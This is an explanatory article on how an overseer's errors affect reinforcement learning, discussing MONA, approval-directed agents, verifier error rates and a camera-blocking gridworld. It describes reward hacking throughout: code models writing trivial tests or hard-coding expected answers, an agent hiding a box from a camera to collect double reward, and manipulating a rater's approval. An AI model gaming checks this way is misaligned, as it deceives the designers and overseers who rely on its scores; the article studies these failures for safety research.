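# Noisy approval in reinforcement learning: how an overseer's errors change what an agent learns, and when imperfect approval still helps

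## What is an approval signal, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a computer program by reward. The program tries actions, receives a number for what it did, and shifts towards actions that earned higher numbers. In chess or Go, the rules of the game determine the number. Tasks such as writing software, answering questions or operating a computer usually have no such rules, so an overseer has to judge the program's behaviour. The overseer may be a person, a simple checking program or another AI model, and the score or accept/reject verdict it gives is the approval signal. Overseers make mistakes, and the training algorithm treats a mistaken score the same as a correct one, so the mistakes also affect what the program learns. Some mistakes only slow the learning, while others teach the program to earn approval for the wrong behaviour.

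### Reward, return and value

The standard vocabulary, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, begins with an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step the agent is in some state s, and its policy, the rule that links states to actions, selects an action a. A reward and a new state follow. An episode is one run of this loop from start to finish, such as a single game or conversation. The return is the sum of the rewards from the present action to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

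G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely "myopic".

Ordinary RL maximises the expected return, so an agent can learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward but makes later reward possible. This ability accounts for much of RL's power in games, but it also causes one of RL's characteristic failures.

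### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) divides it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward on its own. A familiar example is a chatbot that tells users what they like to hear because users rate such replies highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps together to earn a high total reward, and no single one is enough. For example, an agent might first block a camera and then collect the same reward twice.

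A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or an environment response it could react to, so a chatbot's two-thousand-word reply is one step.

One of the paper's test environments allows both multi-step and single-step hacks. A language model receives a programming problem, writes test cases, and then writes a solution, which earns reward according to how many of those tests it passes. In the multi-step hack, the model writes correct but trivially easy tests, then writes code that passes them without solving the problem. The single-step hack needs only the second turn, in which the model writes code that checks for each expected test input and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks harder to catch, because an early action can undermine the evaluation of a later one and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human has seen. They present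 this as a pragmatic argument. A single step that is long enough, or has large enough effects, can be just as hard to judge, so designers have to keep the steps small.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Approval is reward based on a judgement of an action rather than a measurement of its results. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around approval in a 2014 post, which Arbital reproduces as *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He doesn't consider which action leads to the best outcome, so his decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less able. For example, Arthur won't play a brilliant chess move that looks bad to Hugh.

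Christiano expected this arrangement to tolerate mistakes well. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, the agent behaves half-heartedly, and somebody soon notices. He thought an agent with a slightly wrong goal would be worse, because it has a motive to conceal the problem. But in the same post he notes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximises his approval might find and take those actions. Superficial ratings blur the differences between all actions, whereas a misunderstanding raises the rating of a particular action above the rest. Christiano proposed that Arthur's internal reasoning should also proceed by steps that Hugh would approve of, so that Arthur would not look for Hugh's errors. RL on approval scores does not ensure this by itself, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

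Approval can mislead an agent through the size of its scores as well as their order. In a third example from the Arbital text, the overseer makes no factual mistake. Arthur puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh's ratings would correctly identify the best action, but they would give a fatal error the same score as a small detour.

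MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns the idea into a training method. Farquhar and colleagues split the reward for an action into an immediate part, r_I, and an approval part, r_A, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the episode. In state s, training favours the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Ordinary RL favours the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA also accounts for the future, but it relies on the overseer's forecast, whereas ordinary RL learns from the rewards that arrive later. The overseer should therefore base approval on a forecast, not on the action's observed consequences.

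Suppose, using invented numbers for the programming task, that thorough tests score 0.90 for quality and the model's code then scores 0.60 for passing some of them, while trivial tests score 0.85 and the code then scores a full 1.00. Ordinary RL favors trivial tests because their total reward is higher, 1.85 against 1.50. MONA, with the quality score as its approval, favors thorough tests because only the first-step scores of 0.90 and 0.85 affect that choice. An overseer who overrates trivial tests by more than the 0.05 difference would reverse MONA's choice despite its short horizon.

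The paper's Theorem 3.1 states the contrast in terms of incentives. Its proof uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that training maximises. Under ordinary RL, such chains run through every later state and reward in the episode, whereas under MONA they stop at the present state, the immediate reward and the present approval. A MONA agent can therefore gain by influencing the approval it is about to receive, but not by acting to increase rewards at later steps.

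Farquhar and colleagues state two limits of the theorem. First, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its present approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Second, even without an incentive for multi-step hacks, a policy may find one by accident, or pursue one because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere in training. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) describes the first limit as a dependency: MONA addresses one failure mode but in exchange relies on the quality of oversight, which somebody must then ensure or at least bound.

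### A verdict on a whole answer

Much of the evidence about faulty approval comes from a different line of work, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which language models learn mathematics and programming. The model answers a question, and an automatic overseer called a verifier accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier can be an answer checker, a test suite or a judging model. Its verdict is an approval signal in a one-step episode, where the question is the state and the complete answer is the action.

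Theorists call a problem like this a bandit, after the slot machine, where a player pulls an arm, gets a payout, and leaves the machine unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the bandit view of language models, in which an entire response is one action and receives a single reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, build a theory of faulty verdicts on the same view. The fit is imperfect because, as *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) points out, a language model has an enormous number of arms and they are correlated, so what it learns about one answer also affects similar ones.

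A one-step episode has no later rewards, so MONA and ordinary RL have the same objective. An answer that is accepted without deserving it is a single-step hack, which MONA does not protect against. The language-model studies show how error affects this kind of hacking. Their results bear directly on MONA agents, because each of their actions is judged in the same way. The studies mostly don't address errors in foresight, since a checker that compares a finished answer with a key doesn't need to predict anything.

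### Kinds of error

Three distinctions sort the mistakes, and each of them can cut across the others.

An error may be fresh, meaning drawn anew at each judgement, or persistent, meaning repeated whenever the same case comes up. A tired teacher who marks the same essay twice may make a fresh error each time, giving it 62 and then 67. A teacher who wrongly believes that no sentence may begin with "and" will mark the essay down every time. Persistent errors need not follow a pattern. A misprint in an answer key may fall on any question at random, but it spoils the marking of that question every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports a more regular error, in which a mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

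The second distinction is between wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection. A test suite wrongly accepts a faulty program when no test touches the fault. A typical wrongful rejection occurs when a checker compares strings of characters and refuses "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Whether a verdict is an error depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning is an error if the aim was valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters.

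Lastly, errors differ in whether the agent can exploit them. An exploitable error is wrongful approval that depends on a feature the agent can learn to produce. For example, if a driving examiner passes anyone who makes a show of turning their head towards the mirror, candidates can learn to do that. If the same examiner is lenient on rainy days, bad drivers will pass then too, but candidates can't exploit this because they don't control the weather. Gupta and Joshi add that the agent must produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the overseer and the agent, and a flaw that is harmless with a weak model may become exploitable with a stronger one.

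The literature on verifiers often uses a coarser division. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict may depend on whether the answer is correct, but not on the question or anything else about the answer. Otherwise they call it systematic, for example when a certain keyword secures acceptance. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones, and they treat training failures from systematic wrongful acceptance as a special case of reward hacking. Their condition for randomness is stricter than freshness. If a judging model accepts a bad answer one time in three when it contains a certain phrase, and never otherwise, its mistakes may well be fresh, with a new draw at each verdict. The phrase still raises the average reward of a bad answer, so an agent can learn to use it.

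### Error rates and Youden's index

For accept/reject verdicts two rates measure how often an overseer errs. The false positive rate is the share of bad answers that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good answers that it rejects. Rad and colleagues combine them in Youden's index, written J, an old measure from statistics:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

Equivalently, J is the acceptance rate of good answers minus the acceptance rate of bad ones. A perfect overseer has J = 1. At J = 0, the overseer is equally likely to accept good and bad answers, so its verdict gives no information about which is which. Below 0, it accepts bad answers more often than good ones. Graded scores such as MONA's approval need a different measure of error, the gap between the score an action gets and the score it should get.

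| Overseer | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model as verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Misleading (invented) | 60% | 60% | −0.20 |

The error rates of the three real verifiers come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and J is calculated from them by subtraction. The rule-based checker and the language model judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The figures for AceMath-7B-RM come from sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so they are only roughly comparable with the other two.

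AceMath-7B-RM and the language model have similar values of J but make nearly opposite mistakes. If a model in training gets one question in five right, 20 of its 100 answers are good and 80 are bad. The language model accepts about 17 of the good answers and 27 of the bad ones, so about 60% of the rewarded answers are wrong. AceMath-7B-RM accepts about 12 good answers and fewer than 2 bad ones. J is positive for both, and in the theory of Rad and colleagues, its sign determines whether training improves or degrades the model.

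J also depends on the set of answers being judged. Under random error, as Egashira and colleagues define it, both rates stay constant during training, but under systematic error they can change as the model's answers change. For example, a verifier might be flawless except that it accepts any answer containing a certain rare phrase. If one bad answer in a hundred contains the phrase, the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. Once the model has learned to put the phrase into every answer, the false positive rate is 100% and J is 0, even though the verifier is the same.

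## When do errors average out, and when does the agent learn them?

An overseer's errors average out if the agent meets many independent draws of them and the draws have a mean of zero. Suppose that the overseer scores action a in state s as

score = r(s, a) + η,

where r(s, a) is the score the action deserves and η is fresh noise with mean zero. Every action then has an expected score of exactly r(s, a). The expected return of a policy is a sum of such expectations, so it doesn't change either, and the policy that was best under a perfect overseer is still the best.

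The noise does raise the number of judgements the agent needs. If two actions differ in worth by 0.05 and the overseer's scores for each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent needs about 800 judgements of each action before the true gap is twice the standard error of the measured gap. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples that number.

The same holds for policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by RL. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, each sampled answer pushes the model's parameters in the direction that makes the answer more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. *ReDit* (2025), which proposes deliberately adding Gaussian noise to a language model's reward, calculates the effect of that noise. It adds a random multiple of the same direction to each push. These additions have a mean of zero and a variance equal to the noise variance times the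 average squared length of the direction. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) applies this result to the question of how a designer should spend a fixed annotation budget. If judging one episode costs c and leaves a noise variance of σ²(c), the budget buys fewer episodes as c rises, and the variance due to noise is proportional to c × σ²(c). Paying double for each judgement therefore reduces that variance only if it cuts σ² by more than half.

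### Fresh errors that do not have a mean of zero

Errors in accept/reject verdicts can't satisfy the zero-mean condition. A good answer should score 1 and a bad one 0, so an error can only lower a good answer's score or raise a bad one's. If the error rates depend only on whether the answer is good, the expected verdict is the false positive rate for a bad answer and the false positive rate plus J for a good one. In a one-step task with J above zero, good answers still have the higher expected score, so the best policy doesn't change.

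In longer tasks, the constant part can mislead an agent. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, trained agents on CartPole, a game in which a cart balances a pole and earns +1 for every step, up to 200. They randomly replaced some of these rewards with −1. If more than half of the rewards become −1, each further step lowers the expected total, and an agent does best by letting the pole fall. Errors in graded scores can mislead an agent even in a single step. Suppose an overseer grades work 0, 1 or 2 but mistakenly gives 0 to 60% of the work that deserves 2. Excellent work then averages 0.8, while decent work averages 1. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) addresses this general case, in which the errors can change which policy is optimal.

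Wang and colleagues showed that a designer who knows the error rates can undo the bias. They collect the rates in a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that a true reward of level j arrives as level k. Multiplying the list of reward levels by the inverse of C gives a list of substitute rewards, one for each level the agent might observe, whose expected value equals the true reward. In the three-grade example, the agent should count every observed 2 as a 5, since excellent work receives a 2 only 40% of the time and 0.4 × 5 = 2. For accept/reject verdicts the substitutes are

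accepted: (1 − false positive rate) / J
rejected: −(false positive rate) / J.

The language-model verifier in the table above has a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its J is about 0.50. An acceptance should count as 1.32 and a rejection as −0.67. A good answer then averages 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, which is about 1, and a bad one averages about 0.

The correction requires more samples because the substitutes vary more than the original verdicts. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows by a factor of at most order 1/det(C)², and for two reward levels the determinant of C is J. Learning can therefore take about four times as many samples when J is 0.5, and about a hundred times as many when J is 0.1. At J = 0 the substitutes don't exist. The correction worked well in the CartPole experiments. At a noise level of 0.7, a standard algorithm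 called a deep Q-network averaged 17 steps with the noisy rewards and 186 with the corrected ones. Averaging the noisy rewards without correcting them did not help much, and agents trained that way generally failed to reach the best policy.

All this depends on strong assumptions. The chance of an error may depend on the true reward but not on the state or the agent's action, which rules out every exploitable error. The designer must also know C or be able to estimate it. Wang and colleagues can estimate it from the agent's experience if the true reward for each state and action is deterministic. They collect repeated scores for the same case, take the most common one as the truth and count how often the scores differ from it. This procedure would fail if the overseer misjudged a case the same way every time, since the most common score would be wrong. Gupta and Joshi list recent attempts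 to apply the correction to language models.

### Choosing among fixed errors

Persistent errors don't average out, because the agent learns to favour actions whose errors raise their scores. Suppose that four actions are equally good and that the overseer has a fixed error for each, drawn once from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. In one such draw the errors might be −0.7ε, 0.2ε, 1.1ε and −0.4ε. The agent tries all four, finds that the third scores highest and settles on it. Repeating the judgements only makes it more certain of that choice. Although the errors have mean zero, the agent takes the action with the largest one, and the largest of four standard Gaussian draws averages 1.03. The chosen action therefore scores about 1.03ε above its true value on average. With sixteen actions the figure is 1.77ε.

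Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. It does no harm in the example, since all four actions are equally good and only the score is inflated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for options that differ in true worth. Suppose true worth has standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation ε, both Gaussian and independent. Of the winner's measured lead over the average option, a share s²/(s² + ε²) is real and the rest is error. If s and ε are both 1, the best-scored of four options leads by 1.46 on average, of which 0.73 is real. With a perfect overseer, the real lead would be 1.03. With errors twice as large, it is still 0.46. Persistent error of this kind reduces the benefit of choosing the best-scored option, but that choice is still better on average than a random one.

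Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small language models rewrite their own instructions in rounds. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a set of test questions. The set stayed the same from round to round, so an instruction that happened to suit those questions kept its advantage. After 11 to 20 rounds, accuracy had improved over the starting instruction by more on the test questions than on 600 other questions. The difference was 13.6 percentage points with 16 test questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

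Using a new set of questions in every round produced no better final instructions in the one setting where it was tested, with three runs. Theory suggests that new questions would help only a little, because the loop still judges the four rewrites just once before it commits to a winner, so luck in that round fully affects the choice. New questions help more when the same behaviour will be judged again before the agent commits to it. RL usually meets this condition, because a single lucky score shifts the policy only slightly. But a language model almost never writes exactly the same long answer twice, so errors have to average out across similar answers.

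Independent errors are also a mild case. The experiments in *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) include both fresh Gaussian noise on the reward and a fixed bump, which adds a smooth hump of extra reward around one point in the action space at every query. An agent can climb the bump as it would climb real reward, because neighbouring actions share the error. Errors can mislead an agent even when they are small on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a simple regression, fitted to randomised data, predicts outcomes accurately over the options as a whole. Maximising the prediction, however, selects an option from a region where the data were sparse and the model was wrong. That option's real outcome is zero, while its predicted outcome can exceed half of the largest possible outcome.

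### Approval taken from a value function

Some persistent errors do no such harm. An overseer might forecast the future by asking how well a particular expert would do from the state that an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about approval of this form. Write V_π(s) for the return that policy π expects from state s, and let the approval for action a be the expected value of V_π in the next state s′. The MONA agent then maximises

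r_I(s, a) + E[V_π(s′)].

Theorem C.3 covers the case in which π is an optimal policy, with value function V*. An optimal action, by definition, maximises the immediate reward plus the best return obtainable afterwards, which is the quantity above. A MONA agent that maximises this quantity in every state is therefore optimal, although it never looks more than one step ahead. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on speeding up RL, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) had already observed that V* contains all the long-term information a good decision needs.

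In Theorem C.4 the expert may be mediocre, and the conclusion is that the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The proof replaces the expert's actions one at a time. In the first state the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus V_π(s′). The expert's own action was among the candidates, so taking the agent's action once and letting the expert finish yields at least V_π(s). The same argument applies in the second state, where the agent's action followed by the expert is again at least as good as the expert alone. Continuing to the end of the episode removes the expert altogether, and the expected return has not fallen at any stage. In symbols,

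V_π(s₀) ≤ r₀ + E[V_π(s₁)] ≤ r₀ + E[r₁ + V_π(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ V_MONA(s₀),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards for the agent's own actions.

The expert's value function may be far below V* in many states, so as a forecast of what is achievable it contains large persistent errors. But it is coherent, meaning that the forecast for each state equals the reward for the expert's next action plus the forecast for the state that follows. Independent errors on each state break this relation. In a long corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end and a penalty of 0.01 for every step, waiting included, the true value rises by 0.01 with each square. If the overseer always overrates one square by 0.05, that square appears to be worth 0.04 more than the next one, so an agent that reaches it waits there and faces the same comparison at the next step. The value function of an expert who walks to the end can't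 create this trap, however slowly the expert walks, because following the expert never appears to lose anything and waiting appears to lose 0.01.

An expert's performance is also a poor guide to the quality of its approval. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. They guided an agent with the value function of either a short-sighted policy or a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its value function guided the agent better because it rises and falls along the chain much as V* does. With the planning horizon cut by half, the agent found the best policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's. Under Theorem C.4, a MONA agent would still do no worse than either expert, but it might not do any better.

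Both theorems concern the specified reward, which may differ from the one the designer intended. In the programming task, the scores invented earlier total 1.85 for trivial tests and 1.50 for thorough ones. An overseer whose approval perfectly forecast the later specified reward would score the first decision by those totals, and the MONA agent would write trivial tests, just as under ordinary RL. An optimal policy for a flawed reward hacks it, so Theorem C.3's guarantee of optimality includes the hacking. Under Theorem C.4, much depends on the expert. If the expert wouldn't exploit trivial tests, the expert's values give the agent no credit for a future exploit. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent gets at least as much specified reward as the expert, so the agent's own one-step improvements may still be ones the designer wouldn't want.

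### When every forecast may be off by δ

Real approval rarely comes from the exact value function of any policy. A weaker assumption is that the overseer's forecast V̂(s) lies within δ of V*(s) in every state, where the state includes the number of steps left. Suppose that a is the best action and the agent picks b instead. Then b must have looked at least as good:

r(s, b) + E[V̂ after b] ≥ r(s, a) + E[V̂ after a].

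The forecast can flatter b by at most δ and slight a by at most δ. The true worth of b is therefore at most 2δ below that of a. After the step the agent is in a new state, where the best continuation is still open to it, and it can again lose at most 2δ. These losses add up to the whole difference between the agent's return and the optimal one, so over T steps

loss ≤ 2δT.

With T = 50 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 10. If the whole task is worth about 1, the bound is useless, because the agent could hardly lose more than about 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 over 50 steps, the overseer would need forecasts accurate to 0.001.

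In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee proved the version for endless tasks with a discount factor γ, where the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.98, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 50 steps, and δ = 0.1, the bound is 9.8. Mastin and Jaillet cite similar results for finite tasks without discounting. Singh and Yee meant the result as reassurance that small errors in a value function can't cause arbitrarily bad behaviour. They also warned that a small loss need not mean the policy nearly succeeds, because with heavy discounting a policy that never reaches its goal may score only slightly below one that does.

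Errors can do more harm if the overseer estimates each state's value from its estimate for the next state. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) restates a standard lemma that covers this case. If each one-step estimate adds an error of up to ε, the error in the first state's forecast can reach Tε over T steps, and the agent's loss is guaranteed only to be no more than 2T²ε. For 50 steps and ε = 0.1, that limit is 500.

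The bound describes the worst arrangement of errors, and many arrangements are harmless. If the overseer overrates every state by exactly 0.1, then δ is 0.1, but the overseer still ranks the actions correctly and the agent loses nothing. The agent also loses nothing in any state where the best action beats the others by more than 2δ, because errors of at most δ can't reverse that order. The harm depends on how large the errors are relative to the gaps between actions, and in long tasks these gaps are often small because the agent can usually recover from one wasted step. We can't tell from δ and T how often errors will exceed the gaps, so the gridworld experiments on noisy foresight provide information that the bound doesn't.

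### A few badly wrong states

A limit of δ on every error also excludes the cases that worry designers most. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) decided against assuming that observed rewards stay close to true ones, because all their motivating examples violate that assumption. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading, although the reading is correct almost everywhere else. They model such errors with a corruption function that assigns a fixed observed reward to each pair of state and true reward, so an error in a state recurs every time the agent visits it.

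If the corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in all cases. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues define regret as the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. They use the mirror-image argument to show that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

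They then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most a fixed number of states are corrupt, that the agent can travel between all states and stay in any of them, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, the agent can fail almost completely with only two corrupt states. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent explores them all and settles in the state with an observed reward of 1.0. If the true reward there is 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0, the agent loses 0.9 at every step from then on, even though the other eight observed rewards are correct. In general, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred states, two errors amount to an average error of about 0.02 per state, but the agent loses 0.99 per step.

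An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise true reward can fail just as badly. Unless its prior beliefs leave it exactly indifferent, the readings lead it to prefer some state, and an adversary can apply the same swap to that state. This is a worst-case result, in which the adversary chooses where the errors fall, but most of the harm can occur without one. If the overseer misjudged only the top state, the agent would still go there and lose 0.8 per step compared with the best other state, which is worth 0.9, whereas underrating a single mediocre state would not reduce the agent's true reward.

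Everitt and colleagues found two partial remedies. One is to let the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a careful human evaluation outside the shower. If at most q vantage points are corrupt and the agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q of them, a majority vote gives the true reward. The equivalent for approval is to consult several overseers, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. The other remedy is to optimise less hard by choosing at random among the options that score well. In the ten-state example, an agent that picks randomly from the five highest-scored states earns 0.62 per step on average, compared with 0.1 for an agent that always picks the highest-scored state.

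## What happens in a gridworld when noise is added to perfect approval?

Farquhar and colleagues added noise of a chosen size to a perfect forecast to see how often errors in foresight mislead an agent in practice. They used a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Their gridworld, Camera Dropbox, adapts a toy model that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. The agent and the boxes can be arranged in fewer than 2,000 ways, so a computer can work out the best behaviour exactly.

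### One hole, two boxes and a camera

The board has 4×4 squares and two boxes, which the agent can push but not pull. The agent's job is to push one box into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera just outside the bottom right corner points along the bottom row towards the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in, or after 50 steps if it doesn't. Each episode starts from a random position in which neither box is on the edge of the board and both can reach the hole.

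The observed reward, which the agent receives, is +1 for every box in the hole. The intended reward, which the agent never sees, is +1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. Both include a penalty of 0.01 per step. While the camera has a clear view, the two rewards are the same, because the first box ends the episode. They differ once a box in the bottom row blocks the view. The agent can then push in the other box unseen, then walk round and push in the blocking box too.

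Suppose the agent starts in the second row and third column, with box A directly below it and box B directly to its left. The intended behaviour takes five steps. The agent pushes B left against the wall, takes two steps to get above it and pushes it down twice, for a return of 0.95. To hack the reward, the agent first pushes A down into the bottom row. It then moves B to the hole as before, walks round behind A and pushes A along the row into the hole as well. The hack takes 13 steps and has an observed return of 1.87 but an intended return of −0.13.

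### Approval from the intended policy

To simulate a far-sighted overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for the intended reward and used its value function as the overseer's forecast. If that policy needs n more steps to finish from some state, the state's value is 1 − 0.01n. The approval for an action is the value of the next state plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The immediate reward is still the observed one, so the agent still gets reward for both boxes.

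With ε = 0, the approval can make a one-step agent abandon the hack partway through. Suppose six steps have passed, box A is blocking the camera and box B is one push from the hole. Pushing B in earns 0.99 immediately, but the episode continues because A blocks the camera. The best the agent can then do under the intended reward is wait out the last 43 steps, which loses 0.43, so the push scores 0.56 in total. The agent could instead walk round behind A and push that in, which takes seven steps and ends the episode, assuming only boxes obstruct the camera. The first of those steps scores 0.93, more than the push, so the agent goes back for A.

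This protection fails if the agent gets much further. If B were already in the hole and A were one push away, the agent would push A in too. The observed reward for the second box is +1, and the approval covers only what happens afterwards, so the score doesn't reflect the −1 that the designer intended.

### Planning M steps ahead

The experiments also varied the optimisation horizon, M. Farquhar and colleagues did this with value iteration, a method that computes values backwards from the end of a plan. It gives every state a value of 0 at first and then repeats the update

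V(s) ← max over a of E[r(s, a) + V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. After one update, V(s) is the best reward available in one step, and after M updates it is the best total available in M steps. The agent takes the first action of the best M-step plan, then plans again from wherever it lands. M = 1 is MONA and M = 50 is ordinary RL.

Unlike a discount factor, a horizon of M steps gives no weight to rewards that come after step M. With M = 12, a reward on the thirteenth step doesn't count, however large it is. In the example above, an agent without approval can foresee the first box once M reaches 5, but it can foresee the profit from both boxes only once M reaches 13. Horizons from 5 to 12 should therefore produce the intended behaviour.

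The upper limit is not exact. The agent could also finish in five steps by pushing A down and then along the bottom row, and this route happens to block the camera on the first move. The hack then takes only 12 more steps, so an agent with M = 12 that starts this way would switch to it. Farquhar and colleagues note that, in general, an agent can carry out a hack longer than its horizon if the opening moves also lead to reward within the horizon. They think such accidents are much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because long hacks that look good are hard to find by luck.

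A longer horizon does not always raise the agent's return. The paper gives a three-step problem in which the agent makes only one choice, up or down, at the start. The upper path returns 91 in total and the lower one −91. A one-step agent goes up, a two-step agent goes down, and an agent that plans all three steps goes up again. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce this pattern. The one-step agent chooses the better path by luck, and the two-step agent is misled because it counts the second reward but not the third. Because such cases exist, the paper offers no proof that shortening the horizon rules out a given class of hacks. When M is above 1, rewards at later steps also shape what the agent will do there, which changes the value of its present action. According to the paper, this coupling is likely to be fairly benign but hard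 to predict.

The paper is inconsistent about where approval enters a longer plan. The main text adds up the observed rewards over the horizon and adds approval once, at the state where the horizon ends, while the appendix adds approval to the reward at every step. The two versions are the same when M = 1. When M = 2, the appendix's version, taken literally, would reward delay. An agent one push from success would score 0.99 by finishing immediately but 1.97 by waiting one step first, because it would also collect approval for waiting. This problem disappears if approval is the change in value from one state to the next, because the intermediate terms then cancel, leaving only the values at the two ends of the plan. The hacking that the paper reports at long horizons also fits approval at the end of the plan, or approval as a change in value, better than the literal version. The calculations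 below assume approval at the end.

The appendix describes adding the noise "to the value function", which suggests one draw per state, so the error in each state would persist. The appendix doesn't specify whether the same arrangement of boxes gets a separate draw at each time step.

### Results of the sweep

With perfect approval, the one-step agent did not learn to hack, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the one-step agent performed the intended behaviour less consistently, and good performance required a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues report that even with large noise they could find a horizon at which the agent did well without any hacking. They show the share of starting positions that led to failure, intended behaviour or hacking as shaded areas, but don't give the rates as numbers.

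The experimenters found that horizon by using the intended reward, which a designer normally lacks, to see where hacking began. A designer who had only the observed reward would see returns rise with M and might mistake the rise for progress, since the hack earns about twice as much as the intended behavior.

The width of the safe range depends on how much longer the hack is than the task. On larger boards, both take more steps and need longer horizons, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In another variant, the researchers replaced the two solid boxes with four semi-translucent ones and required one, two or three of them to block the camera. This lengthened the hack more than the task, so the agent could use longer horizons without hacking. The variant also allowed a worse hack, pushing in more than two boxes, which the researchers tracked separately. They note that a designer usually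 won't know how complex the hack is and would have to guess cautiously. If the hack is quicker than the honest solution, no horizon is long enough for the solution but too short for the hack, and safety depends entirely on the approval.

### Why small errors do so much damage

An error of 0.1 is small compared with the rewards in this gridworld, which are around 1, but large compared with the difference in value between a good move and a bad one. Moving away from the goal makes the path only two steps longer than moving towards it, so the two moves differ in value by about 0.02. If each move's score has an independent error with standard deviation ε, the difference between the errors has standard deviation 1.41ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.14, seven times the difference in value, and the worse move scores higher 44% of the time.

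Noise can make the agent miss the final push, even though that push earns a reward. Suppose the camera has a clear view and the agent stands above box B, which is one push from the hole. Pushing scores 0.99. Walking into the wall leaves the agent in place and scores 0.98, because the overseer correctly forecasts that the agent can still finish next time. The two moves away score 0.97. If a finished episode receives an exact approval of zero, only the three worse moves carry errors, and any of them may score highest. At ε = 0.1, the agent makes the winning push 18% of the time, less often than if it chose among the four moves at random.

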